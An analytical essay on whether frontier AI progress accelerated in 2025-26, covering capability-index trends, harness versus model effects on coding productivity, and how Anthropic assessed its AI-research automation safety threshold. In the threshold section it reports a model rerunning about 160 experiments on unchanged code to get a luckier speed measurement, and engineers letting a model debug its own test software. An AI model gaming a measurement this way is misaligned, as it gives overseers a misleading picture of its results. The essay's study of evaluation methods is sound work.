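The first new evidence seemed to suggest that Mythos Preview was an outlier. Opus 4.7, released nine days after the card, was only about 1.0 point above the old line, and Opus 4.8 was also on trend. But both belong to a smaller class of model than Mythos Preview. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz saw Opus 4.7's position as evidence that Mythos Preview was above the line because of its size. On that view, Anthropic got a one-off gain from building a bigger model, and progress within the Opus class hadn't changed.

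Anthropic's calculation of the slope ratio excludes any model that doesn't set a new record, so Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 left the ratio unchanged even though both were evidence against a general acceleration. This is a serious weakness when testing whether a high score was an outlier. An unusually high score raises the record that later models must beat, and models that land on the old trend line then drop out of the calculation.

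Claude Mythos 5 was a better test because it did advance Anthropic's frontier. Anthropic reported that it was above the old trend line by about as much as Mythos Preview had been. The company concluded that capability was still improving at a roughly constant rate and not accelerating further, which is what we would expect from a step change.

Opus 5 then became the first Opus model above the line. Anthropic gave it an AECI of 162.1 (95% interval 158.0 to 167.3), compared with 161.3 for Mythos 5 (157.3 to 165.4). Opus 5 nominally has the highest score, but the two are too close to separate. Anthropic left Opus 5 out of the slope calculation as well. Size is now a less complete explanation, because a model outside the Mythos class has reached the same level. Anthropic doesn't think Opus 5 shows a further acceleration but calls the picture "not conclusive".

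An outlier now looks unlikely, because Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5 are all above the trend line. But the three results aren't independent, because Anthropic judged the models with many of the same benchmarks. A choice of benchmarks that favours its newest models would raise all three results.

It is much harder to distinguish a step change from a doubled pace. The two predictions for Mythos 5 differ by only 2.3 points, and the uncertainty interval around its score extends about four points on either side. By late July the predictions were four points apart, still no more than the uncertainty in one model's score. Anthropic's interpretation is the simplest one that fits, but the data would look much the same if the pace had doubled in April.

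Results from future models should make it easier to tell a doubled pace from a step change. Anthropic could keep the line it fitted through Opus 4.6, fix the breakpoint at Mythos Preview, and record how far above that line each new model scores, including models that don't set records. By April 2027, a doubled pace would put its best model nearly 14 points higher than a step change alone would, a gap large enough to detect even with the current margins of error.

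## Was it the model, the software around it or the people using it?

Nathan Lambert noticed the improvement in Claude Code only weeks after Claude Opus 4.5 came out, and suspected that a small product change had caused it. He acknowledged in Interconnects that the gains might be "real (or perceived)". If he was right about the timing, the new model can't fully explain the improvement, because Claude Code had already been running on it for weeks.

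At least six things could produce the same feeling, and each would leave a different pattern in the evidence.

| Possible cause | Pattern we would expect |
|---|---|
| A new model | The gain arrives when a user switches models and disappears if they switch back |
| A new harness | The gain arrives with a software update, and older models improve too |
| Lower prices or looser usage limits | Each attempt succeeds as often as before, but people make more and longer attempts |
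| Growing skill and trust | The gain arrives gradually, on different dates for different people |
| Free time over the December holidays | The gain appears mostly in personal projects and fades when people return to work |
| Imitation | Enthusiastic reports follow well-known posts, while records of work barely change |

Several of these factors could affect the same person. A programmer might read an enthusiastic post in December, spend the holidays on a hobby project and return to work more skilled at instructing an agent.

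Some of them can also move a user past a usefulness threshold when the model hasn't improved. The programmer in the first section didn't use model C, because its 47% success rate was just below her break-even point. Each row of the next table changes one of her times.

| What changes | Specify | Review | By hand | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 min | 20 min | 60 min | 50% |
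| She gets quicker at writing instructions | 5 min | 20 min | 60 min | 42% |
| A new harness makes results easier to check | 10 min | 12 min | 60 min | 37% |
| She tries a similar job in a language she barely knows | 10 min | 20 min | 90 min | 33% |

Any one of these changes would make model C worth using. If she switched to model D in the same week, she would probably credit D with the improvement.

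### Tests of the harness

In February 2026, METR tested whether Claude Code and Codex help models finish longer tasks. It ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its time-horizon tasks, and compared the results with those from its own general-purpose harnesses. The harness for Opus 4.5 was ReAct, a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and takes another. For GPT-5 it was Triframe, which uses copies of the model to suggest a strategy, propose several actions and rate them, then carries out the highest-rated action.

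Claude Code and Codex should have had an advantage. Their developers had optimised them for these families of models, while METR hadn't tuned its harnesses for any particular family. Both also give the model much more elaborate instructions than METR's harnesses do, including to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

METR checked whether the differences could be luck by recalculating the time horizons on many random resamples of the data, a method called bootstrapping. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%. This suggests that GPT-5 may do better in METR's harness, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

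To check whether Claude Code had run short of tokens, METR raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million, but the estimated horizon barely changed. However, METR's versions of the two commercial harnesses were rough, and its researcher thought that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might have helped moderately.

The test makes a very large advantage from the harness unlikely, but a smaller one could still matter. The researcher doubted, for example, that using GPT-5-Codex, a variant of GPT-5, would more than double the horizon. The horizon METR measured grew only about 1.5-fold from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. So a harness effect that METR wouldn't call huge could be as large as the model improvement programmers were discussing.

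GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. The benchmark consists of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported that Astra scored 62.7% in the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% in another that uses context-management features designed by OpenAI. The model was the same, so the 37-point gap comes from the harness and how well it suits Astra. Anyone who compared an older model in the first harness with Astra in the second would overestimate how much the new model had improved.

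A harness that makes no difference on one benchmark can greatly change the score on another. METR's tie and ARC Prize's gap are compatible because they involve different models, tasks and harnesses. One possible explanation for the different results is context management, which determines which earlier information a model can still use late in a long task. This may matter more when a model is playing a game and has to remember what many earlier moves revealed than when it is programming and can reread the files.

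METR's test also leaves out the user. The agents worked alone from start to finish, whereas people using Claude Code and Codex often check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report offering further help, although there was no user to read it.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests what an unattended test misses. In real sessions, 35% of Claude Code's stops were to offer a choice of approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague request. Of the interruptions by users, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. (Claude sorted the cases into these categories.) A harness that makes plans easy to read, questions easy to answer and changes easy to inspect would save a user time on specifying and reviewing. In the programmer's case, quicker review lowers her break-even point from 50% to 37% but doesn't change the success rate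 on an unattended test.

METR's comparison also doesn't settle whether Claude Code changed between November and the turn of the year, as Lambert suspected, because it was with ReAct, not with an earlier version of Claude Code.

### Longer turns and a changing user base

Anthropic also measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, which Anthropic calls a turn. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable, so most uses of Claude Code looked much the same as before. The people who wrote about a jump may have been describing the rare, ambitious jobs with the longest turns.

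The longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that if the models' ability were the only cause, their length should have jumped at each launch. It suggests that experienced users were also learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work, and that the product itself was improving.

This is reasonable evidence that the model wasn't the sole cause, but weaker evidence about how much it contributed. Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which blurs sudden changes, and users may take weeks to try harder jobs on a new model. A more capable model may also finish the same job sooner, which would shorten its turns just as people began giving it longer jobs.

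Growth in the number of users can also change the percentile. Suppose a product's existing users make a million turns in a month, and 1,000 of those last longer than 45 minutes. The 99.9th percentile is then 45 minutes. The next month, existing users behave the same way, but newcomers add another million turns, of which only 200 are that long. Now 1,200 of the two million turns, or 0.06%, exceed 45 minutes, so the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes. An influx of enthusiasts with a higher share of long turns than existing users would raise it.

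Something like this may have happened in early 2026. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and its longest turns became somewhat shorter from mid-January. Anthropic offers two explanations: the new users, and people returning to work after the holidays, who may have swapped hobby projects for more narrowly defined tasks. The second explanation, which Anthropic presents as a hypothesis, slightly supports the idea that free time was a cause of the December enthusiasm. The newsletter Latent Space read the chart as showing a recovery when Opus 4.6 came out in February. That would be the closest thing in this record to a jump at a release, but it is weak evidence because it is a single recovery soon after a dip with several possible causes.

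People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while those who had reached 750 did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have been unusually trusting from the start, so learning may not explain the whole difference.

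Anthropic's own staff are probably a more stable group. From August to December 2025, their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, and Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Newcomers are unlikely to explain these changes, but better models, a better harness or more skilful staff could. Anthropic gives figures only for the start and end of the period, so we can't tell whether the improvement was concentrated around the release of Opus 4.5. Claude also judged which tasks were hardest and whether they succeeded.

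Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses later Claude Code data from client companies, separates turns by model, and reports that Opus 4.7 increased how long agents can run. The 99.9th percentile turn length for Opus 4.6 had been steady at 70 to 100 minutes. For Opus 4.7 it started lower, spiked above 150 minutes during early adoption and settled near 90. Since 90 minutes is within the older model's range, the data are better evidence of a burst of experimentation than of a lasting gain. Early adopters may also bring their most ambitious jobs to a new model.

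There are other reasons for caution. The Opus 4.7 line begins in mid-March, a month before Anthropic released the model, so either some customers had early access or the dates are wrong. Long turns don't always contain much work. One agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for automated checks to finish, and another looked for something every ten minutes and produced nothing.

Retention would be more informative than the length of turns. If a model is the first that can do a certain job, people who need that job done should still be using it months later, after the curious have left. But price and habit can also keep people using a model, so researchers should compare its retention with that of older models among similar customers.

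### Following the same developers

The best way to tell whether users have learned or the group of users has changed is to follow the same people. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many pull requests (proposed sets of code changes) per engineer within a year. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

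The company put no limits on seats or tokens, so looser limits can't explain the increase there. Pressure from management doesn't explain much of it either, since output changed little at the date of the announcement and each developer's gains began when they started using AI.

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, and subtracted the change among coworkers whose use of AI hadn't changed. Output rose by about 12% at first, reached 1.5 times its earlier level after three months, and almost doubled after nine. Their main estimate, which adjusts for anything that affected the whole company in a given month, is a 1.46-fold gain at April 2026 levels of AI use.

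They then tried to separate better models from growing experience. Their equation, slightly simplified, is

log(pull requests) = developer's usual level + a step for each model release + β log(1 + lines of AI-written code so far).

The study included one step each for the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. To check whether the steps measured the models' effects, the researchers added an invented release in August 2025, when no new model came out. It appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. AI use was rising so fast across the company that almost any date would have looked like a turning point, so the study can't show how much Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 contributed.

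The coefficient β on accumulated AI-written code was positive, which could mean that developers got better with practice. But models also improve as people accumulate experience, so β might partly reflect the models' progress. Comparing colleagues within the same month reduces this problem because they had the same models available. With that control, β was 0.025, so tenfold more accumulated AI-written code went with about 6% more pull requests. Skill could explain this, but productive people also accumulate more code of every kind, and keen users may adopt new models sooner. For these reasons, He and colleagues treat β as an association.

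The share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%, and it did rise fastest after Opus 4.5 came out. We would expect this if many developers passed their break-even points at around the same time. However, the company controls the label, and its campaign to use more AI was under way during the same period.

The company also changed how it reviewed code. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. He et al. deliberately count such changes as part of the effect of adopting AI. That makes sense for a manager deciding whether to buy the tools, but it means the 1.46-fold gain doesn't measure what the models could do by themselves.

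The project matters as well. Adopting AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. A developer who moved from an old project to a new one could have noticed a jump in AI's usefulness even if the model had not changed.

### More code, but how much more software?

The timing is clearer in Epoch AI's analysis of the people who build Codex. Epoch AI examined the public work of 41 core contributors and used three AI models to estimate how long each change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. It then counted the days on which one person's output would have taken at least 24 hours without AI, which is more than anyone could do by hand in a day.

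| Quarter | Days worth at least 12 hours | Days worth at least 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October to December 2025 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January to March 2026 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April to mid-June 2026 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The share of days worth at least 24 hours of unaided work grew fivefold in the first quarter of 2026, just after the reports of a jump. But a count of extreme days exaggerates changes in typical ones. If the hours follow a log-normal distribution, as durations often do, the two percentages in each row imply that the median day rose from about 3.8 hours to 5.0, an increase of about a third, which would be noticeable but not dramatic.

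This is good evidence that something changed that winter, because it relies on finished work rather than memories. It can't identify the cause, because the contributors were improving the harness they worked on and we don't know which models they used. Epoch AI says the figures are at most an upper bound on time saved, since people without AI would have built less or built something different.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and estimated how much three generations of tools increased the number of code changes the developers saved. Autocomplete raised the number by 40%, interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. These generations differ mainly in the software around the model and in how people work with it, but later tools also tended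 to run on better models, so the gains combine the effects of better models with those of the other changes.

The gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. LeadDev reports that developers with autonomous agents wrote 741% more lines of code but made only 65% more pull requests and 20% more software releases. (A later summary from MIT Sloan gives 30% for releases.) Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps across four app marketplaces, but no increase in total usage.

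They explain the pattern with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI and human effort, a low value, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Raising A to 2.8, a 180% increase, while H stays the same raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise it by just 26%, because people would still have to decide what to build, review it and release it. A programmer could therefore be right that a new model transformed her coding while her company's releases barely changed. For the same reason, a flat release count is weak evidence that a model didn't improve.

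*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) looked for differences between models in the code that remains after editing, using 401 sessions of AI-assisted work at a software company. For each session, it divided the net number of lines added by the total number added and deleted. A session that adds 100 lines and deletes 30 has a ratio of 70/130, or 0.54. The average ratio was about 0.55 for both the Opus models and the cheaper Sonnet models, with a difference of −0.003 (95% confidence interval from −0.075 to 0.069).

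This doesn't show that the models were equally capable. The ratio ignores whether the code works, and a good clean-up that deletes old code can lower the ratio. Developers also chose which model to use, often Opus for planning and Sonnet for carrying out the plan. In a controlled experiment by the same team, Sonnet passed every test on 71% to 75% of 55 programming tasks, compared with 29% to 38% for Haiku, a still cheaper model. The experiment compared a different pair of models, but it shows that success rates can reveal large differences between tiers.

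Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also ranked eight groups of sessions by model version to check whether combining several versions had hidden a difference. They found no trend, although the data couldn't rule out a moderate one. The repository and the developer mattered considerably more than the tier of model that wrote the code. The ratio is therefore better evidence about people and projects than about whether Opus 4.5 was a step change.

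Survival can be measured more literally by how soon someone modifies a line after it joins a project. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), code from the Copilot agent changed at about 0.65 times the rate of human code in the same 53 repositories, while code from the agent Devin changed at about 1.06 times the human rate. These figures compare whole products, each with its own models, harness and users. Only 13 repositories in the study contained both Claude Code's work and human code, so the study provides little evidence about the tool at the centre of the late-2025 reports.

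### A two-by-two test

To separate the effect of a new model from that of a new harness, an experimenter needs to test the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. Most users experience only the old model in the old harness and the new model in the new one. The table gives success rates for three invented cases that would look identical to these users.

| Case | Both old | New model only | New harness only | Both new |
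|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly the model | 40% | 64% | 42% | 66% |
| Mostly the harness | 40% | 42% | 64% | 66% |
| The combination | 40% | 48% | 46% | 66% |

The *main effect* of the model is its average gain across the two harnesses. In the first case, the new model adds 24 points in both harnesses, so its main effect is 24 points. The harness's main effect is 2 points. The second case is the reverse.

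In the third case, the new model adds 8 points in the old harness and 20 in the new one, so its main effect is 14. The new harness adds 6 points with the old model and 18 with the new one, so its main effect is 12. The difference between the model's two gains, 20 − 8 = 12 points, is the *interaction*. Of the 26-point improvement, 8 points come from the new model alone, 6 come from the new harness alone, and the other 12 appear only when a user has both.

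In the third case, neither the new model nor the new harness is enough by itself for a programmer who breaks even at 50%, but together they take her well past that threshold. She could truthfully say that she wouldn't have got there without the new model, and a colleague could say the same about the harness.

METR's preliminary measurements suggest that the effect of a harness may depend on the model. Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while GPT-5 did better in Triframe. But METR's February test paired each commercial harness with only one model, so it couldn't measure this interaction. To do that, METR would also need to run an older Claude model in both Claude Code and ReAct.

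Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues have proposed, but not run, a related experiment. They would keep the model fixed and add to the harness in stages, first letting the agent run tests, then search code, then write tools and save them for reuse. This would show which parts of the harness help. But because the experiment uses only one model, it couldn't show whether a better model gets more out of the same tools.

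Adding people makes the design harder, because someone who has solved a task once will be faster the second time. One solution is to give each task to four programmers, each using a different combination of model and harness, and rotate the combinations across tasks so that everyone uses all four. Each programmer's starting combination should be random. Every combination should have the same token budget, so that price and usage limits can't explain the results, and a shared list of tasks prevents one group from having more hobby projects than the others. Hiding the model's name would reduce the effect of its reputation, although people will usually recognise a new harness.

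The experimenter should also keep testing the old combination until the end of the experiment. If its success rate rises from 40% in the first month to 45% in the last, on tasks of the same difficulty, the programmers have probably become more skilled. An experimenter who tested the old combination first and the new one afterwards would have credited those five points to the new products.

Detecting the interaction takes far more data than detecting the main effects. In the third case, about 100 jobs per combination would give an 80% chance of detecting the model's 14-point main effect at the usual 5% significance level. The same chance of detecting the 12-point interaction would take about 520 jobs per combination. Giving every combination the same tasks reduces both numbers somewhat, because differences in task difficulty then largely cancel out.

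Without an experiment, public records are the next best option. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists traces that agents leave on GitHub, such as co-author credits on changes. The researchers see room for studying how a new underlying model affects an agent's work, but warn that these records are partial and that the tools change rapidly. Comparing work before and after a release would be most useful if the software around the model stayed the same, but that software changed when Opus 4.5 came out.

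For Lambert's puzzle, the experiment would test both Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the late November and early January versions of Claude Code. If both models did better in the January version, a product change would be a good explanation for the delay. If only Opus 4.5 improved, the update probably let people use an ability the model already had at release. If neither improved, more likely explanations would be Lambert's growing skill, the projects he chose or the excitement around him.

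## How do AI developers decide that a model has crossed a safety threshold?

Anthropic has a similar problem attributing its own progress. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for automating AI research. To apply it, the company has to judge how much of its progress comes from Claude and how much from its staff, tools and computing power. Anthropic is worried about a feedback loop in which models help build better models faster than anyone can work out how to make them safe.

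For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic asked whether the model could do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher. If it could, Anthropic would have to describe the main risks from a model that pursues its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. The model would also need stronger protection against theft, which Opus 4.6 already had.

By April the threshold was much higher. In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that a model crosses it if it can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for example by achieving two years of progress in one. Speed-ups from hiring or more computing power don't count. Anthropic moved its concern about misaligned models to a separate threshold, which it believes several older models would meet. "Not crossed"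 therefore means something different for Opus 4.6 than for Mythos Preview.

### When the tests stop ruling anything out

Anthropic used to rely on a set of machine-learning tasks to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold. A model that fails them lacks skills that a researcher needs, but one that passes might still be unable to do a researcher's job, because the tasks are short and well defined.

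| Task | Level to beat | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up a low-level program | 300× (40 hours of expert work) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4× (4 to 8 hours) | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Forecast a time series (lower error is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar language | 90% of complex tests (40 hours) | 69% | 66% | 77% |
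| A second suite of research tasks | 0.6 | 0.604 | 0.612 | 0.65 |

Mythos Preview beat every level except the one for the compiler. Opus 4.6 missed the 40-hour level on the first task but reached 427× when Anthropic gave it an experimental harness. Failing in the standard harness was therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the skill.

Opus 4.6 also narrowly failed an easier test, solving an average of 21.2 out of 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified when it needed 22.5 to pass. But OpenAI's audit found serious faults in many of that benchmark's hardest problems, so this failure is also weak evidence that the model is below the safety threshold.

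Anthropic concluded that the tests no longer gave useful evidence and said Opus 4.6 was in a "gray zone". It also disclosed that its engineers, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it. Anthropic didn't consider this a significant risk, because it had found no evidence that the model had dangerous goals of its own, but warned that staff in a hurry may accept changes they don't fully understand.

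### The survey of 16 staff

Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic based its decision on Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff. The company asked them whether the model, with improvements to its harness and tools, could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already replace one.

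Anthropic then contacted the five who hadn't answered "unlikely". Some of them had contradicted themselves, for instance by also saying that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic reports that all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It gave the final result as 0 out of 16.

The company hadn't decided beforehand how many positive answers would matter, saying only that it would expect many, across most kinds of work, if a model had crossed the threshold. The final decision belonged to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of applying the policy. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz described the procedure as several teams reviewing one another's work before the chief executive "decides whatever he wants".

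For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the harness. Anthropic didn't follow up with them this time but suspected the numbers would have fallen if it had.

At most five of 18 people therefore gave a worrying answer about Mythos Preview, compared with five of 16 who initially did so about Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview a striking leap over Opus 4.6. The leap may not have brought the model closer to replacing a researcher, or staff may expect more of a replacement as they get used to better models. The survey may also be too small to detect the difference.

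The Opus 4.6 survey also agrees with the late 2025 reports from programmers outside the company about which upgrade felt bigger. No participant thought the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than the one from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5. METR's time horizons suggest the opposite, since the unusual gain, if there was one, came with Opus 4.6. The survey, however, records only 16 people's recollections of the two upgrades.

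### METR's review

In its February risk report, Anthropic repeated the survey result and argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It then gave METR confidential material, including the survey questions, and asked for a review. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate.

The most serious problem was the survey's answer scale. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%. If all 16 respondents had thought the chance was 40%, the result would still have been unanimous.

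The wording could also have nudged people towards low answers. The survey's introduction described it as one of the main inputs for ruling the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered both this framing and the small sample minor issues.

The follow-up had a similar weakness, because Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers implied a higher risk. It could therefore correct overestimates of the model but not underestimates. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries of the conversations. It learned that one of them had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 people below 50% and one unknown. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and published a second version of its review that assumed the correction.

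In METR's own trial, developers misjudged how much AI had helped them, so METR doubted that Anthropic's staff could judge such things well. METR also pointed out a gap in the argument. If models did all the coding, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research wouldn't be fully automated, but it might still speed up enormously.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from outside the report. Its own tests had shown the model's limits, and after months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 was automating an important field of research. This evidence reasonably supports a verdict in April, when METR finished its review, but Anthropic released the model in February, before the public had used it. There would also be much less evidence from public use for Mythos Preview, which only a few organisations could use.

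The review was only partly independent because Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants to limit that right to redactions in future.

### Why did Anthropic's index bend?

Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's capability index. The company uses the index as another rule-out test, because if overall progress hasn't sped up, AI can't have sped it up. This time progress apparently had sped up, so Anthropic gave four reasons why it didn't think AI was responsible.

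Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews, in which the people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Their accounts would settle the matter if outsiders could check them, but Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish. It gave external reviewers more information and doesn't report in the card whether they agreed. The interviews also cover only the gains that Anthropic could trace. People would find it harder to remember many small contributions from AI spread across hundreds of experiments.

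Anthropic also argued that the index reflects only past research. Whatever accelerated the work on Mythos Preview happened before the model existed, so any AI responsible would have been an older one. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objects that this should make people more worried, because if weaker models had already caused a large acceleration, a stronger one would probably cause a larger one. Anthropic's argument does show that the index can't rule out a large acceleration from Mythos Preview itself, which would appear only in later models.

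Another reason was that early claims about the model's research did not fully hold up. In its first weeks of use inside the company, several people said it had made a major contribution on its own. Anthropic checked these claims and found that each contribution was real but smaller or different from what people had thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's plan. This is useful evidence against the strongest claims. But as Anthropic acknowledges, it again checked only claims that pointed towards the threshold, so it would have missed any contributions that people had overlooked.

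Anthropic's remaining reason was that the productivity gains from Mythos Preview would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale. Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI, though their answers varied widely and this figure is the geometric mean. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much uplift, or about 40-fold.

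### The dispute over the fourfold figure

Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, doubts both the fourfold productivity gain and Anthropic's estimate of its effect. On the gain, it points out that "four times as productive" can mean several things. The most demanding meaning is that AI helps the company as much as if every employee did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. A weaker meaning is that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI. People may do much of that work only because AI makes it easy, as in METR's survey of technical workers.

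Anthropic didn't publish the question, so outsiders can't tell which meaning its staff had in mind. Redwood Research guesses that the true figure under the demanding meaning is about 1.55.

It then estimates what any such gain would do to AI progress. If employees work L times as fast and the computing power for experiments stays the same, research speeds up by

R = L^0.55.

Redwood Research attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the rest to larger training runs, which don't get any faster. Overall progress therefore speeds up by

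P = ⅔R + ⅓.

| Speed of employees | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55× (Redwood Research's guess) | 1.3× | 1.2× |
| 4× (Anthropic's survey) | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| 5.3× | 2.5× | 2.0× |
| 40× (Anthropic's estimate of what a doubling needs) | 7.6× | 5.4× |

Anthropic and Redwood Research both conclude that Mythos Preview didn't double the pace of progress, but for different reasons. Anthropic accepts that the uplift is large but thinks it does little for progress, while Redwood Research thinks uplift does a lot for progress but that the real gain is small. Applying Redwood Research's formula to Anthropic's fourfold gain gives 1.8, which is close to the threshold of 2.

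Redwood Research considers any exponent from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, and over that range a fourfold gain speeds up progress by between 1.3 and 2.1 times. For a 40-fold gain to produce only a doubling, the exponent would have to be about 0.25, just outside the range. Anthropic hasn't published its calculation, but it could still be right if computing power is a hard limit, so that faster researchers mostly wait longer for their experiments.

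The two sets of critics also disagree about how to fix the surveys. METR wants more respondents, neutral wording and the option to give any percentage. Redwood Research would rather hear from the employees who have thought hardest about what uplift means, even if they aren't typical. Redwood Research's advice suits a technical question such as the speed of AI progress, while METR's suits a question that every researcher can answer about their own job, such as whether a model could replace them.

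None of Anthropic's four reasons is conclusive. The company says the most important factor was its daily experience of using Mythos Preview, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one of its examples, the model had finished speeding up a program and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on unchanged code, to try to get a faster measurement by chance. That would be unacceptable from a senior researcher. Anthropic admits that outsiders can't easily check this judgement, and it was less confident in its conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

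### Verdicts on later models

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its later models. In July, it found that Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Claude Mythos 5 and not close to replacing its staff. In September, it said that Claude Opus 5.5 was "far from" replacing them and that its measures showed no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. The company said external testing was consistent with this.

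The verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, is more disputed. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that METR had estimated days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. He argues that Anthropic couldn't confidently say that the threshold hadn't been crossed.

METR's figure is for a later model that Anthropic uses internally, not for Mythos 5.2, though Mowshowitz considers the two reasonably close. The figure may describe research alone or all AI progress. If it describes research alone, Redwood Research's formula converts the central estimate of 1.9 to an overall speed-up of 1.6, and the upper end of three to 2.3. Either way, the central estimate is below two and the upper end is above it. This supports Mowshowitz's complaint about confidence better than it supports a claim that Anthropic has crossed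 the threshold.

Outsiders may not have checked the company's broader case either. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, could have asked for an external review of the August risk report but hadn't, according to Mowshowitz's post on the report.

### Acting on what can't be ruled out

OpenAI has handled this kind of doubt differently in cybersecurity, applying safeguards before it had proof that a model had crossed a threshold. When it launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it treated the model as "High", the level below "Critical", as a precaution. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and that it had paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls. OpenAI formally classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, two days before the release began.

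Anthropic does the same for some risks. It struggled to tell whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, so it applied the safeguards for a model that could. For Opus 4.6, it also wrote the risk assessment required under the old research threshold, while maintaining that the model hadn't crossed it. Under the new policy, however, Anthropic has not treated any model as having crossed the research threshold, despite growing doubt about automated research.

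Written thresholds also leave room for interpretation. Anthropic's higher biological threshold covers models that can "significantly help" certain groups create weapons far more destructive than known ones. Anthropic concedes that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already do this by making people more productive. It decided that the threshold meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert, and planned to revise the wording. This was probably the original intent, but a developer that interprets its own rule after seeing the results loses some of the benefit of writing it in advance.

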